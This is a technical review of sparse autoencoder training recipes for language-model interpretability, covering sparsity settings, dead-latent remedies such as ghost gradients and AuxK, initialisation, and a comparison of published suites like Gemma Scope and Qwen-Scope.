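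A larger test had 50 features, with 11 present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all of them correctly. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, yet the SAE's squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. Ranking SAE designs by reconstruction error at a low L0 can therefore favour the wrong dictionary.

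The damage is also hard to undo. When the researchers began training with an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE learned the correct features. When they began at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end.

### Choosing L0 for a language model

Nobody knows how many features a real activation contains, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure, the average similarity between decoder directions:

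c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

If two otherwise unrelated latents each have a component of 0.3 along the same third feature, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.09. Widespread mixing should therefore raise c. In the test with 50 features, c was lowest at the correct L0 of 11.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens. On both models, c rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents were most accurate near the same L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the researchers estimated that the right L0 was 200–250. Most of the open SAEs they surveyed on Neuronpedia, a site for browsing SAE latents, had an L0 below 100.

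The evidence from language models is weaker than the evidence from artificial data. It covers only a few layers of two small models, and classifiers might improve at a higher L0 simply because more information gets through. An L0 of 200 also does not necessarily apply to other widths. In an artificial test with half as many latents as features, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11. The researchers recommend c mainly for ruling out L0 values that are much too low, because on Gemma c stays almost flat over a wide range. Using c also requires training several SAEs. An automatic version that adjusts L0 during training worked on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

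Results from Gao and colleagues also suggest an upper limit on k. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, many latents became dense at k = 512 and single-latent classifiers got worse. Below that, a higher k generally helped the classifiers but made latents harder to describe with simple token patterns.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows a similar trade-off on artificial data with 16,384 known features, about 34 of them present at a time. As L0 rose from 15 to 45, latents missed fewer occurrences of their features but produced more false positives.

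Korznikov and colleagues used the same benchmark and found that a much higher k did better. TopK's average similarity between true and learned directions was 0.64 at k = 20 and 0.83 at k = 100, although 100 is almost three times the number of features present. This fits the claim that setting L0 too low is worse than setting it too high, but suggests that setting it too high may do little harm. BatchTopK scored only 0.32 at k = 20. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not tested TopK separately in their 2025 paper and expected it to behave like BatchTopK. That assumption now looks less safe.

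Some designs choose the number of active latents for each input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) sets k with a linear classifier that estimates how complex the text is. *SoftSAE* (2026) learns the number during training, which takes more computation. Such methods can produce very high values. In *ClasSAE* (2026), Top-AFA averaged 1,184 active latents, while most of the other designs compared used about 380.

### Selecting by direction instead of size

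A latent whose decoder direction matches a feature can still be inactive almost all the time, because other latents score higher. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that comparing decoder directions cannot reveal this. The score itself may be partly responsible. Ignoring biases, a latent's score is the dot product of its encoder direction w and the activation x. If w has length 1, this equals ‖x‖ cos(x, w), so a longer x raises the score of every latent for which cos(x, w) is positive.

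Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that this is a poor way to select latents. Most modern language models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each block reads it, so direction matters far more than length. When the researchers swapped directions between random pairs of tokens, the model's predictions changed 219 times as much as when they swapped lengths. They propose the score

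s = eᵇ ‖x‖ᵃ cos(x, w) + bias

where x has the decoder bias subtracted, w has length 1, and training learns a and b. With a = 1 this is the usual score, up to a constant factor, and with a = 0 only direction counts. For example, one token might have length 10 and a cosine of 0.3 with some latent, and another length 2 and a cosine of 0.9. The usual score ranks the first token higher, 3 to 1.8. With a = 0.26 and no constant factor or bias, the second wins, 1.08 to 0.55.

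Naihin and Stambler trained BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents and k = 80 on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, using 500 million tokens. The table shows explained variance and the accuracy, over eight datasets, of classifiers that use the single best latent. Both are averages over three seeds.

| Score | Explained variance | Single-latent accuracy | Latents judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.770 | 66.7% | 20.1% |
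| One learned a for all latents | 0.769 | 80.8% | 21.3% |
| Separate a for each latent | 0.771 | 81.3% | 19.2% |

The new score greatly improves the best latent for each task but does not make a typical latent easier to interpret. Most of the gain came from latents that the standard SAE lacked. About 8,700 of the standard SAE's latents had a close match in the new one. The other 56,000 had 86% of their activations on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. Using only the matched latents shrank the gap in accuracy from 14.9 percentage points to 2.0. The learned a averaged 0.26 in the shared version and 0.08 in the separate one, but training started from a = 0, so these low values are weaker evidence than if it had started from 1.

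The standard SAE's results on long vectors raise doubts about the baseline. Its explained variance was −184 on the longest quarter of tokens. Naihin and Stambler attribute this to the quarter's small variance compared with the total. But the SAE explained 77% of the variance across all the tokens, so the quarter's variance would have to be about 200 times smaller than the total, which would be surprising for the longest vectors. Massive activations may be involved, since they are especially disruptive in Qwen-2.5-7B. Gao and colleagues had already removed differences in length by normalising each token before training, but the main comparison does not include an SAE trained that way.

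The gain was smaller on Gemma-2-2B (3.4 percentage points) and with TopK instead of BatchTopK (5 to 7 points). The standard score did better on sentiment classification and in deep layers of models that use LayerNorm. The researchers did not test the new score with JumpReLU or gated SAEs.

### The choice between TopK and JumpReLU

TopK and BatchTopK make it much easier to get a chosen L0. In *ClasSAE*, SAEs with a target L0 of 380 ended at 380 with TopK, 381 with BatchTopK and 383 with JumpReLU. JumpReLU can therefore get close too, but its penalty must be tuned or designed to aim for a target L0. It also needs an artificial gradient for its thresholds, as well as a choice of bandwidth and starting threshold, although Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that their defaults carried over well to other models and layers. TopK needs none of these, but it is slower because it has to find the largest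 values at every step. The same group got similar results in much less time with an approximate search. TopK SAEs also usually need an auxiliary loss to prevent dead latents.

TopK's main disadvantage is that it has to use k latents even for a token that needs only one. BatchTopK lets the number vary by token, but all its latents still share one threshold. The shared threshold seems to matter most when L0 is high. In *Sparse but Wrong*, JumpReLU and BatchTopK behaved similarly on Gemma-2-2B at low L0, but JumpReLU gave much better classifiers at high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a single threshold can be too low for some latents and too high for others, while JumpReLU can adjust the threshold for each latent.

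At moderate sparsity, BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform similarly. On SynthSAEBench, their latents detected the known features almost equally well at an L0 of 20 or 25. BatchTopK is then more convenient, especially for training a series of SAEs at different L0 values, because the researcher sets L0 directly. JumpReLU may be safer when the right L0 is unknown. In the test with 50 artificial features, a wide range of penalties led JumpReLU SAEs to an L0 close to the correct value of 11.

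## Dead latents, initialisation and the training schedule

Most of the latents in a wide SAE can die during training. A dead latent still takes up memory and computation but adds nothing to the reconstruction. Since 2023 researchers have tried several ways of reviving dead latents, and newer recipes rely more on initial weights and training schedules that keep latents alive. Few groups have tested these choices one at a time. In the best-known case of misplaced credit, researchers credited a method for good SAEs although a bug was stopping it from working.

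Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The table compares them with the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4. Both groups called a latent dead if it was inactive for 10 million tokens.

| Language model | Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
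| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

Widening the Claude dictionary eightfold, from 4.2 to 33.6 million latents, gave only 4.3 times as many live latents. The GPT-4 SAE was half as wide as the widest Claude SAE but had more live latents. The language models and sparsity mechanisms also differed, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the remedies for dead latents. But when Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 without their remedies, up to 90% of latents died.

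Some latents counted as "dead" do fire, but rarely. A latent that fires on average once every 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million tokens. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many BatchTopK latents counted as dead at an L0 of 15 still fired occasionally. They suspected that these SAEs had converged to poor solutions.

### Why latents die

A dead ReLU latent has a negative encoder value on every token, so it gets no gradient. Only a change elsewhere, such as in the decoder bias, can make it active again.

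An L1 penalty makes this more likely, because it pushes a latent's activation down every time the latent fires. The reconstruction error pushes the activation back up if the latent has a useful decoder direction, but a new latent with a random direction usually gets no such push. Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* reports that an SAE on MLP activations had no dead latents, but that more than half of its latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction, while their decoder directions looked random. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024), a series of informal research notes, explained them as latents that the L1 penalty had suppressed before they found a useful direction.

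TopK has no penalty, but a latent that never ranks among the k largest gets no gradient either. Simon and colleagues showed that many latents can be in this position before training starts. If γ is the size of the mean activation relative to the variation between tokens, the expected dead shares at the start are roughly

ReLU: Φ(−C/γ)

TopK: Φ(t − C/γ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, C is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 tokens, and t depends on the share of latents that TopK keeps. When TopK keeps 64 of 8,192 latents, t is about 2.42. With these values and a γ of 5, 20% of latents are dead with ReLU alone and 94% with TopK. At a γ of 15, the figures are 39% and 98%.

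Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried, but on many protein and vision models, most latents stayed dead even at the best settings. They also found that a high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty can kill latents that start out alive, so if an SAE trained on a language model has many dead latents, the training settings may well be the cause.

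### Resampling

Resampling, the method Bricken and colleagues used in 2023, gives dead latents new weights aimed at activations that the SAE reconstructs badly. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version for residual stream SAEs:

```
every 1,000 training steps:
    if more than 80% of latents are dead, skip this round
    for each latent active on fewer than 5 tokens since the last check:
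        find the token in the batch with the largest error r = x - x̂
        reset the latent so that it points along r
```

In that design each latent can use only some of the coordinates, so latents assigned the same token still get different directions. In an ordinary SAE, each dead latent needs a different token, or the dictionary would fill with copies.

In the same 2023 tests that cast doubt on shuffling, Arthur Conmy found that resetting dead latents to ordinary random weights worked much worse than aiming them at badly reconstructed inputs. Resampling can keep nearly all latents alive. Gao and colleagues resampled four times when training their ReLU baselines on GPT-2, and these baselines had about as few dead latents as their TopK SAEs, or fewer.

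Each round of resampling makes the loss jump, and training has to continue long enough for it to settle again. Resampling can also leave a new latent with the old one's settings. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports runs on the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, in which the reconstruction collapsed. Every run that left the thresholds of resampled latents unchanged became at least partly unstable, while none of the runs that reset them collapsed.

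### Ghost gradients

In January 2024, Anthropic proposed ghost gradients, which work continuously instead of in rounds:

1. Run the SAE normally and compute the error r = x − x̂.
2. Run it again using only latents that have been inactive for 2 million tokens, with exp(z) in place of ReLU(z), where z is the encoder value.
3. Rescale the combined output of these latents to half the length of r.
4. Compute the squared distance between this output and r, rescale it to match the ordinary reconstruction error, and add it to the loss.

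Both scale factors are constants in the gradient calculation. The exponential is needed because its slope is never zero. If z = −2, the ReLU has a value and slope of 0, while the exponential has a value and slope of 0.14, so training can raise z. The half-length output is always too short to match r, and this also tends to push z upwards.

The extra pass for ghost gradients roughly doubles the SAE's computation. Anthropic thought this was often worthwhile, since more than half the latents in a very wide SAE could be dead even with resampling. Its SAEs trained with ghost gradients had very few dead latents, often none, and did at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of live latents.

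Within weeks, Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) reported what looked like an independent success. Each of his 12 SAEs had about 25,000 latents. All latents were alive from layer 6 onwards, and 80–86% were alive in the first four layers. Each SAE took 3 hours to train, compared with 20 hours for an earlier one of similar quality that needed resampling. Bloom credited ghost gradients, a learning-rate warm-up and a better starting value for the decoder bias.

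Within a day, a reader found that the code computed exp(ReLU(z)) instead of exp(z). For a dead latent, ReLU(z) is 0, so the result is always 1 and its gradient is 0. The extra loss could still change the latent's decoder direction, but it gave no gradient to the encoder weights that had to change for the latent to fire.

Bloom then ran ablations and found that the SAEs were good even though ghost gradients had not been working. The later layers had few dead latents because he had also halved the dictionary width. A corrected version of ghost gradients did reduce dead latents further. The smaller dictionary and shorter training run also explain the faster training. The earlier SAE had about 50,000 latents and trained on a billion tokens, while the new ones had half as many latents and trained on 300 million tokens. This reduces width times tokens by a factor of 6.7, which matches the drop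 in training time.

Anthropic reported in February that its code also had a bug, which marked every latent as dead at the start of training, and that fixing it made the training loss worse. Ghost gradients had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in first tests on larger ones. An unsigned note, *A note on ghost grads*, describes another mistake. Several independent implementations added the decoder bias to the dead latents' output, but x̂ already includes that bias, so it should not count again towards the error.

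By March, after bug fixes and other changes, Anthropic no longer saw meaningful gains from several of its earlier improvements, including ghost gradients. In April, it dropped ghost gradients and resampling because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training and neither method lowered the loss.

Bloom's reimplementation therefore supports the claim that ghost gradients reduce dead latents, but not the claim that good SAEs need them. The April recipe did not fully solve the problem either. When Templeton and colleagues used it on Claude 3 Sonnet, 35% and 65% of latents died in the two wider dictionaries.

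### The AuxK loss

Gao and colleagues kept the idea of training dead latents on the remaining error but made it cheaper. Their AuxK loss works as follows:

e = x − x̂

ê = W_dec z_dead

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

The vector z_dead keeps the encoder values of the 512 highest-scoring dead latents and sets everything else to zero. The weight α is usually 1/32. Because the encoder values are already available from the normal pass, AuxK adds about 10% to the computation. On very large runs, AuxK occasionally produced invalid numbers, and the code then set the term to zero for that step.

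Other groups have also found that AuxK limits dead latents. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) reports that it prevented a rise in dead latents, though the paper confusingly calls it "Ghost Grad". *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) tested TopK SAEs on text embeddings from a search system rather than residual stream activations. With 64 active latents, AuxK reduced the average number of dead latents over three seeds from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216. With 128, the average fell from 1,296 to 184.

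Unlike ghost gradients, AuxK gives no gradient to a latent whose encoder value is negative on every token, because it uses a ReLU. It can directly train only latents that have positive values too small to be in the top k.

Simon and colleagues tested this on artificial activations. Latents that had lost the TopK competition came back within about 200,000 steps, with or without AuxK, as the winning latents shrank. But the shrinking pushed some other latents below zero, where they got stuck. AuxK helped mainly by preventing these new deaths. When γ was 30 or more, most of the stuck latents had been below zero from the start, and AuxK did little for them. They could recover only as the decoder bias slowly learned the mean activation, so initialising the bias at that mean works much better.

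### Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose

In spring 2024, Anthropic and Gao et al. both described a simpler way to keep latents alive. They initialised each latent's encoder row to point in the same direction as its decoder column, then let the two change separately. Cunningham et al.'s 2023 SAEs had kept them equal throughout training.

Initialising each latent's decoder direction to match its encoder row should help keep the latent active. For example, take x = (3, 4), with a squared length of 25, and a latent whose encoder row is (1, 0). Its activation is 3. If its decoder direction is also (1, 0), it reconstructs (3, 0) and the squared error falls from 25 to 16. With a random decoder direction of length 1, the error would rise on average to 25 + 3² = 34, so training would push the activation down.

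In Gao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, the matching initialisation and AuxK accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents in an SAE with 2 million latents. In a narrower SAE, the matching initialisation also substantially reduced reconstruction error, and carefully scaling the encoder rows had no further effect. The matching initialisation is one of the best-supported parts of the recipe and adds no compute to training.

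There is less published evidence for later initialisation schemes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes setting each latent's encoder bias so that about 10,000 latents fire on each token at the start of training, regardless of dictionary size. In a dictionary of a million latents, each latent therefore starts out active on about 1% of tokens. A sparsity penalty that grows throughout training then reduces the number of active latents. Notes by Sam Stevens describe another Anthropic method, which places the initial directions where the model's activations are most common.

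The 2025 recipe also adds a small penalty for inactive latents:

λ_P × sum of ReLU(θᵢ − fᵢ) ‖dᵢ‖

where θᵢ is the latent's threshold and dᵢ its decoder direction. Anthropic found this extremely helpful against dead latents. As printed, the formula uses the activation fᵢ, which is fixed at zero for an inactive latent and so gives its encoder no gradient. Anthropic calls the term the "pre-act loss", so a reimplementation should probably use the encoder value before the threshold.

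### Optimiser and schedule

Nearly all SAE recipes use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. This causes a problem when decoder directions have to keep a length of 1. The part of a gradient that lies along the direction d only changes its length, and renormalising undoes that change. But it still affects the size of Adam's steps, so the usual practice is to remove it first:

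g ← g − (g · d)d

Suppose d = (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (0.68, 0.74). The part of the gradient along d is (0.6, 0.8), which leaves a useful part of (0.08, −0.06). Adam's first step uses only the gradient's signs and moves every coordinate by the same amount. The signs are (+, +) for the full gradient and (+, −) for the useful part, so a first step computed from the useful part alone goes seven times as far in the useful direction.

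Adam also adds a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, to the number it divides by. Gao and colleagues averaged gradients over batches of 131,072 tokens, which could make the gradients smaller than 10⁻⁸, and they used an ε of 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰. If a gradient has a typical size of 10⁻⁹, the usual ε cuts the step to about a tenth of its intended size, while theirs cuts it to about 60%.

Warm-ups protect latents that have not yet learned a useful direction. A learning-rate warm-up starts with small steps so that a large early update does not push a latent permanently below zero. A sparsity warm-up raises λ gradually from zero. Anthropic did this over the first 5% of training in its April 2024 recipe and over the whole run in 2025. Anthropic also reduces the learning rate to zero over the last 20% of training, which lets the weights settle.

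The next table lists the evidence for each setting.

| Setting | What it should prevent | Published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions of length 1 | Escaping an L1 penalty | Slightly lower error even with TopK, which does not need it (Gao and colleagues) |
| Removing the gradient along d | Wasted Adam steps | Slightly lower total loss (Bricken and colleagues) |
| Decoder bias starting at the mean or median | Latents dead from the start | Large effect at high γ, little on GPT-2 or Pythia (Simon and colleagues) |
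| Adam's averaging rates, 0.9 and 0.999 | Noisy or unstable steps | No major gain from tuning them (Gao and colleagues) |
| Clipping large gradients | Divergence | Necessary on GPT-4 at high learning rates (Gao and colleagues) |
| Learning-rate warm-up | Early deaths | Better reconstructions on a one-layer model's MLP (Conmy) |
| Sparsity warm-up | Early deaths | None reported |
| Final learning-rate decay | Noise in the final weights | No consistent reduction in the tokens needed (Gao and colleagues) |

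Researchers use a sparsity warm-up mostly because earlier recipes did, though it has a clear rationale. The evidence for decaying the learning rate at the end of training is mixed. Gao and colleagues saw no consistent benefit in convergence, but informally noticed fewer dead latents when they lowered the rate late in a run. Anthropic acknowledged in both 2024 and 2025 that it had not tested every part of its recipe separately.

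Recipes also differ in how they initialise the decoder bias. Gao and colleagues start it at the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the activations, while Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 recipes start it at zero. Bloom thought that using the median had helped avoid uninterpretable dense latents, but that the mean might work just as well.

The learning rate needs tuning. Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate that still converges scales inversely with the square root of the dictionary width, so an SAE four times as wide needs about half the rate. They also averaged the weights over recent steps, which made training slightly less sensitive to the learning rate.

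### Fine-tuning on the language model's predictions

Squared error treats an error in a direction that later layers ignore as being just as bad as an equally large error in a direction they use. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) describes a related worry, that SAEs trained this way may learn features of the dataset instead of features of the model. End-to-end training addresses this by running the rest of the language model on the SAE's reconstruction and comparing its next-token probabilities with the original ones:

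KL = sum over tokens t of p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t))

where p comes from the unmodified model and q from the model with the reconstruction spliced in. If p gives two possible tokens 50% each and q gives them 80% and 20%, the KL divergence is 0.22 nats. It is zero if the predictions are identical.

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on this objective from the start. On GPT-2 Small, these SAEs needed fewer active latents than ordinary ones for the same increase in the model's loss when reconstructions replaced the original activations. Training them takes more computation, because every step has to run the later layers forwards and backwards.

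Karvonen's 2025 method avoids most of that extra computation by training on squared error first and adding the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. This shrank the increase in loss from splicing in the autoencoder's reconstructions by 20–50%, so an increase of 0.20 nats would fall to between 0.10 and 0.16. Small trainable adapters gave similar gains, and combining the methods added little, which suggests that they correct much the same error.

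Fine-tuning does reduce the extra language-model loss caused by splicing in SAE reconstructions, but the improvement is narrow because this is close to what the fine-tuning directly optimises. On SAEBench, some scores rose and others fell, depending on the SAE design and the task. Fine-tuning therefore makes most sense for work that runs the language model on SAE reconstructions, such as circuit analysis, and there is less reason to add it when the aim is only to find interpretable latents.

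## How the published recipes compare

Research groups usually take an earlier SAE recipe, change the sparsity mechanism, and keep most of the other settings without retesting them. The table lists nine recipes in order of publication. The Anthropic 2024 row combines that April's training update with the later Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs. Most of the last row comes from *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A dash marks a figure missing from the table, though it may have been published.

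| Recipe | Site | Width | Tokens | Sparsity and L0 | Input scaling | Remedy for dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Residual stream | – | About 10 million | L1 | – | None |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | MLP neurons | 512 to 131,072 | 8 billion | L1 | – | Resampling |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Residual stream, middle layer | 1.0, 4.2 and 33.6 million | – | L1 times decoder length; L0 under 300 | Average length √d | Matching initialisation |
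| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Residual stream, late layer | Up to 16 million | 40 billion for the widest | TopK, various k | Each token centred, then scaled to length 1 | Matching initialisation, AuxK |
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Residual stream, MLP and attention outputs | 16K to 1 million | 4 to 16 billion | JumpReLU with L0 penalty, various L0 | Mean squared length 1 | Matching initialisation |
| Llama Scope, 2024 | Residual stream, MLP and attention outputs | 32K and 128K | – | TopK, L0 about 50 | – | – |
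| Anthropic, January 2025 | General method | – | – | JumpReLU with a growing penalty | – | Penalty on inactive latents |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Residual stream, MLP and attention outputs | 16K to 1 million | Not published | JumpReLU with quadratic L0 and frequency penalties, Matryoshka loss; L0 10 to 150 | Mean squared length 1 | Matching initialisation |
| Qwen-Scope, 2026 | Residual stream | 32K to 128K | 0.5 billion | TopK, L0 50 or 100 | Extreme norms removed | AuxK |

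### Lines of descent

Lieberum and colleagues subtract the decoder bias before encoding and remove the gradient along each decoder direction, and they credit both steps to Anthropic's 2023 recipe. They initialise the encoder as the decoder's transpose, following both Anthropic's 2024 update and Gao and colleagues. Their input scaling is similar to Anthropic's but uses different units, so λ values from one recipe do not apply to the other.

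In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, Anthropic's scaling convention gives activations an average length of 48, and Gemma Scope's gives them a length of about 1. Switching from Gemma Scope's convention to Anthropic's multiplies the squared error by 2,304 and an L1 penalty by 48, but leaves an L0 penalty unchanged. To keep the same trade-off between error and sparsity, the sparsity coefficient λ has to rise 48-fold with L1 and 2,304-fold with L0. The JumpReLU bandwidth would scale with the activations, from 0.001 to 0.048.

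For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues kept Gemma Scope's learning rate, batch size, bandwidth, starting thresholds, shuffling method and decoder constraint. They replaced the linear L0 penalty with a quadratic one, added a penalty on frequent latents, and lengthened the sparsity warm-up from 10,000 steps (41 million tokens) to 50,000 steps (205 million tokens). They also added a Matryoshka loss, which trains each nested part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own.

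For a few of the SAEs, they then borrowed the fine-tuning methods of Braun and Karvonen, with this objective:

loss = (MSE + αβ KL) / (1 + β), where α = MSE / KL

MSE is the squared reconstruction error, and KL is the divergence used in end-to-end training. The factor α brings the two terms to the same size, so β sets their relative weight whatever the layer or width. Training treats α as a constant when computing gradients. Because of this scaling, the loss always equals the MSE, so tracking whether the predictions are improving requires recording the KL separately.

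An outsider could not rebuild Gemma Scope 2 exactly, because the technical paper leaves out the token budget and the sizes of the nested groups. The paper lists single sparsity (L0) targets, such as 10, 50 and 150, but Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (2025) gives ranges of 10–20, 30–60 and 90–150, so a user who needs an exact L0 should measure it.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also adapted Gemma Scope's recipe outside Google. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained a suite called Qwen3-Instruct SAE on the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. They kept Gemma Scope's bandwidth and its unusual Adam setting of β₁ = 0, which means that each step uses the current batch's gradient without averaging in earlier ones. Their batches were five times as large and their sparsity warm-up had a fifth as many steps, so the warm-up covered the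 same 41 million tokens. The paper gives a linear L0 penalty but also lists a target L0, which a linear penalty does not have, so they probably used something like the quadratic version. Their table of other suites omits the million-latent SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 and the 128K ones in Qwen-Scope.

The TopK recipes are based on Gao and colleagues' recipe. Qwen-Scope copies their AuxK loss, including its weight of 1/32, and almost all of its SAEs had a negligible number of dead latents after training. Llama Scope makes larger changes. It starts with a high k and lowers it during training, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that lowering L0 is much safer than raising it. It also ranks latents by activation times decoder length, which is similar to how Anthropic's 2024 penalty weights activations.

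### Standard and abandoned practices

Almost all the recipes now use the matching initialisation. Nearly as many fix decoder directions at length 1, although Anthropic's penalty and Llama Scope's ranking both include the length, which makes the constraint unnecessary. AuxK has become standard for TopK and BatchTopK but not for JumpReLU. Neither Gemma Scope paper lists any special loss for dead latents.

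Researchers first dropped tied weights, in which the encoder and decoder share a single matrix. None of the recipes in the table after Cunningham and colleagues' uses them. Ghost gradients were in use from January to April 2024. Resampling disappeared from the large suites at about the same time, though some small projects still use it.

The large suites no longer use the plain L1 penalty either. Most groups dropped it before Delisle and Tan showed in 2026 that it has an advantage in reproducibility.

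### JumpReLU or TopK

Google DeepMind's suites use JumpReLU, while Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope use TopK. Both Gemma Scope papers justify the choice by saying that JumpReLU has proved slightly better than the alternatives at trading sparsity against reconstruction, and He, Wang and colleagues repeat this almost word for word. All three rely on earlier work, chiefly the 2024 comparison on Gemma 2 9B, where JumpReLU's margin over TopK was small. None of the three suites comes with a new comparison, so their agreement is not independent evidence for JumpReLU.

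McDougall and colleagues give a more practical reason, which is that JumpReLU lets them penalise frequent latents directly. TopK and BatchTopK can run more efficiently on hardware, because the number of active latents is known in advance and the code can skip the inactive ones. For models that span several layers, McDougall and colleagues say they typically train with BatchTopK and then convert to JumpReLU. Llama Scope also converts its TopK SAEs to JumpReLU. The activation function in a released SAE is therefore not a reliable guide to how its developers trained it.

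### Outliers

Recipes also differ in how they handle activation vectors with very large norms (see the table of recipes). Deng and colleagues filter out these vectors, which they saw most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. They credit the filter to dictionary_learning, an open-source training library by Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen and Aaron Mueller. They do not give the cutoff, so users cannot tell exactly which tokens they excluded from training.

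### Token budgets and learning rates

Token budgets differ by a factor of 80 among the large suites, from 0.5 billion for Qwen-Scope to 40 billion for the widest GPT-4 SAE. Batch sizes also vary widely. Dividing the token budget by the batch size gives the number of weight updates. The next table includes the original BatchTopK experiments by Bussmann and colleagues and the 2026 runs by Naihin and Stambler. The first row assumes that the GPT-4 run used the same batch size as the researchers' other SAEs.

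| Run | Learning rate | Batch size | Tokens | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 | Tuned, lower for wider SAEs | 131,072 | 40 billion | 305,000 |
| Gemma Scope, 16K latents | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,096 | 4 billion | 977,000 |
| Gemma Scope, 1 million latents | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,096 | 16 billion | 3.9 million |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,096 | Not published | Not published |
| Bussmann and colleagues | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,096 | 1 billion | 244,000 |
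| Qwen-Scope | Not published | Not published | 0.5 billion | Not published |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE, 1.7B model | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,480 | 5 billion | 244,000 |
| Naihin and Stambler | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2,048 | 0.5 billion | 244,000 |

Three of these runs made the same number of updates but used 0.5, 1 and 5 billion tokens. The run with the most tokens in the table made fewer than a tenth as many updates as Gemma Scope's widest SAEs. Training on more tokens can therefore mean using larger batches, which make each update less noisy, rather than training for longer.

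The number of training tokens still matters for rare features. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens appears about 50 times in 0.5 billion tokens and 900 times in 9 billion. Two teams at Alibaba chose these amounts for SAEs of the same width on Qwen3-8B, one for the base model and the other for the chat model. Alibaba Cloud says that 0.5 billion tokens gave broad feature coverage but reports no comparison with a larger sample. Koriagin and colleagues' results suggest that a sample of this size is enough for good explained variance, but explained variance is a weak measure of how well an SAE captures rare features.

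Gao and colleagues measured how the number of tokens needed for convergence grows with the number of latents, n:

tokens ∝ n^0.6 on GPT-2 Small, and n^0.65 on GPT-4

Gemma Scope's widest SAEs have 64 times as many latents as its narrowest. By this rule they would need 12 to 15 times as many tokens, but they got four times as many. Either the narrow SAEs had more data than they needed or the wide ones stopped training before they converged, and the published figures don't show which.

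The learning rates are just as hard to reconcile. Under Gao and colleagues' square-root rule, the largest usable rate would fall eightfold from Gemma Scope's narrowest SAE to its widest, but Lieberum and colleagues used one rate throughout. A rate low enough for the widest SAE is also safe for the narrower ones. It trains them more slowly, but the runs were long enough that this may not have mattered. Gao and colleagues also found that the best rate for training to convergence is about a quarter of the best rate for a fixed compute budget, so short and long runs should not use the same learning rate by default.

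The recipes differ partly because the teams had different amounts of compute. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 2,000 SAEs and used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, while He, Wang and colleagues had 14 GPUs.

### An ordinary research run in 2026

Most SAE papers train a few SAEs rather than a suite. Naihin and Stambler's main experiment is typical, and their settings are unusually well documented:

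| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Activations | Residual stream, layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, 4,096 dimensions |
| Text | 500 million tokens of FineWeb |
| Dictionary | 65,536 latents, an expansion factor of 16 |
| Sparsity | BatchTopK, k = 80 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵, with a 1,000-step warm-up and a linear decay over the last 20% |
| Dead latents | AuxK with weight 1/32 on the top 2,048; dead after 10 million inactive tokens |
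| Decoder | Directions of length 1, bias starting at the geometric median |
| Encoder | Starts as the decoder's transpose |
| Gradient clipping | Maximum norm of 1 |

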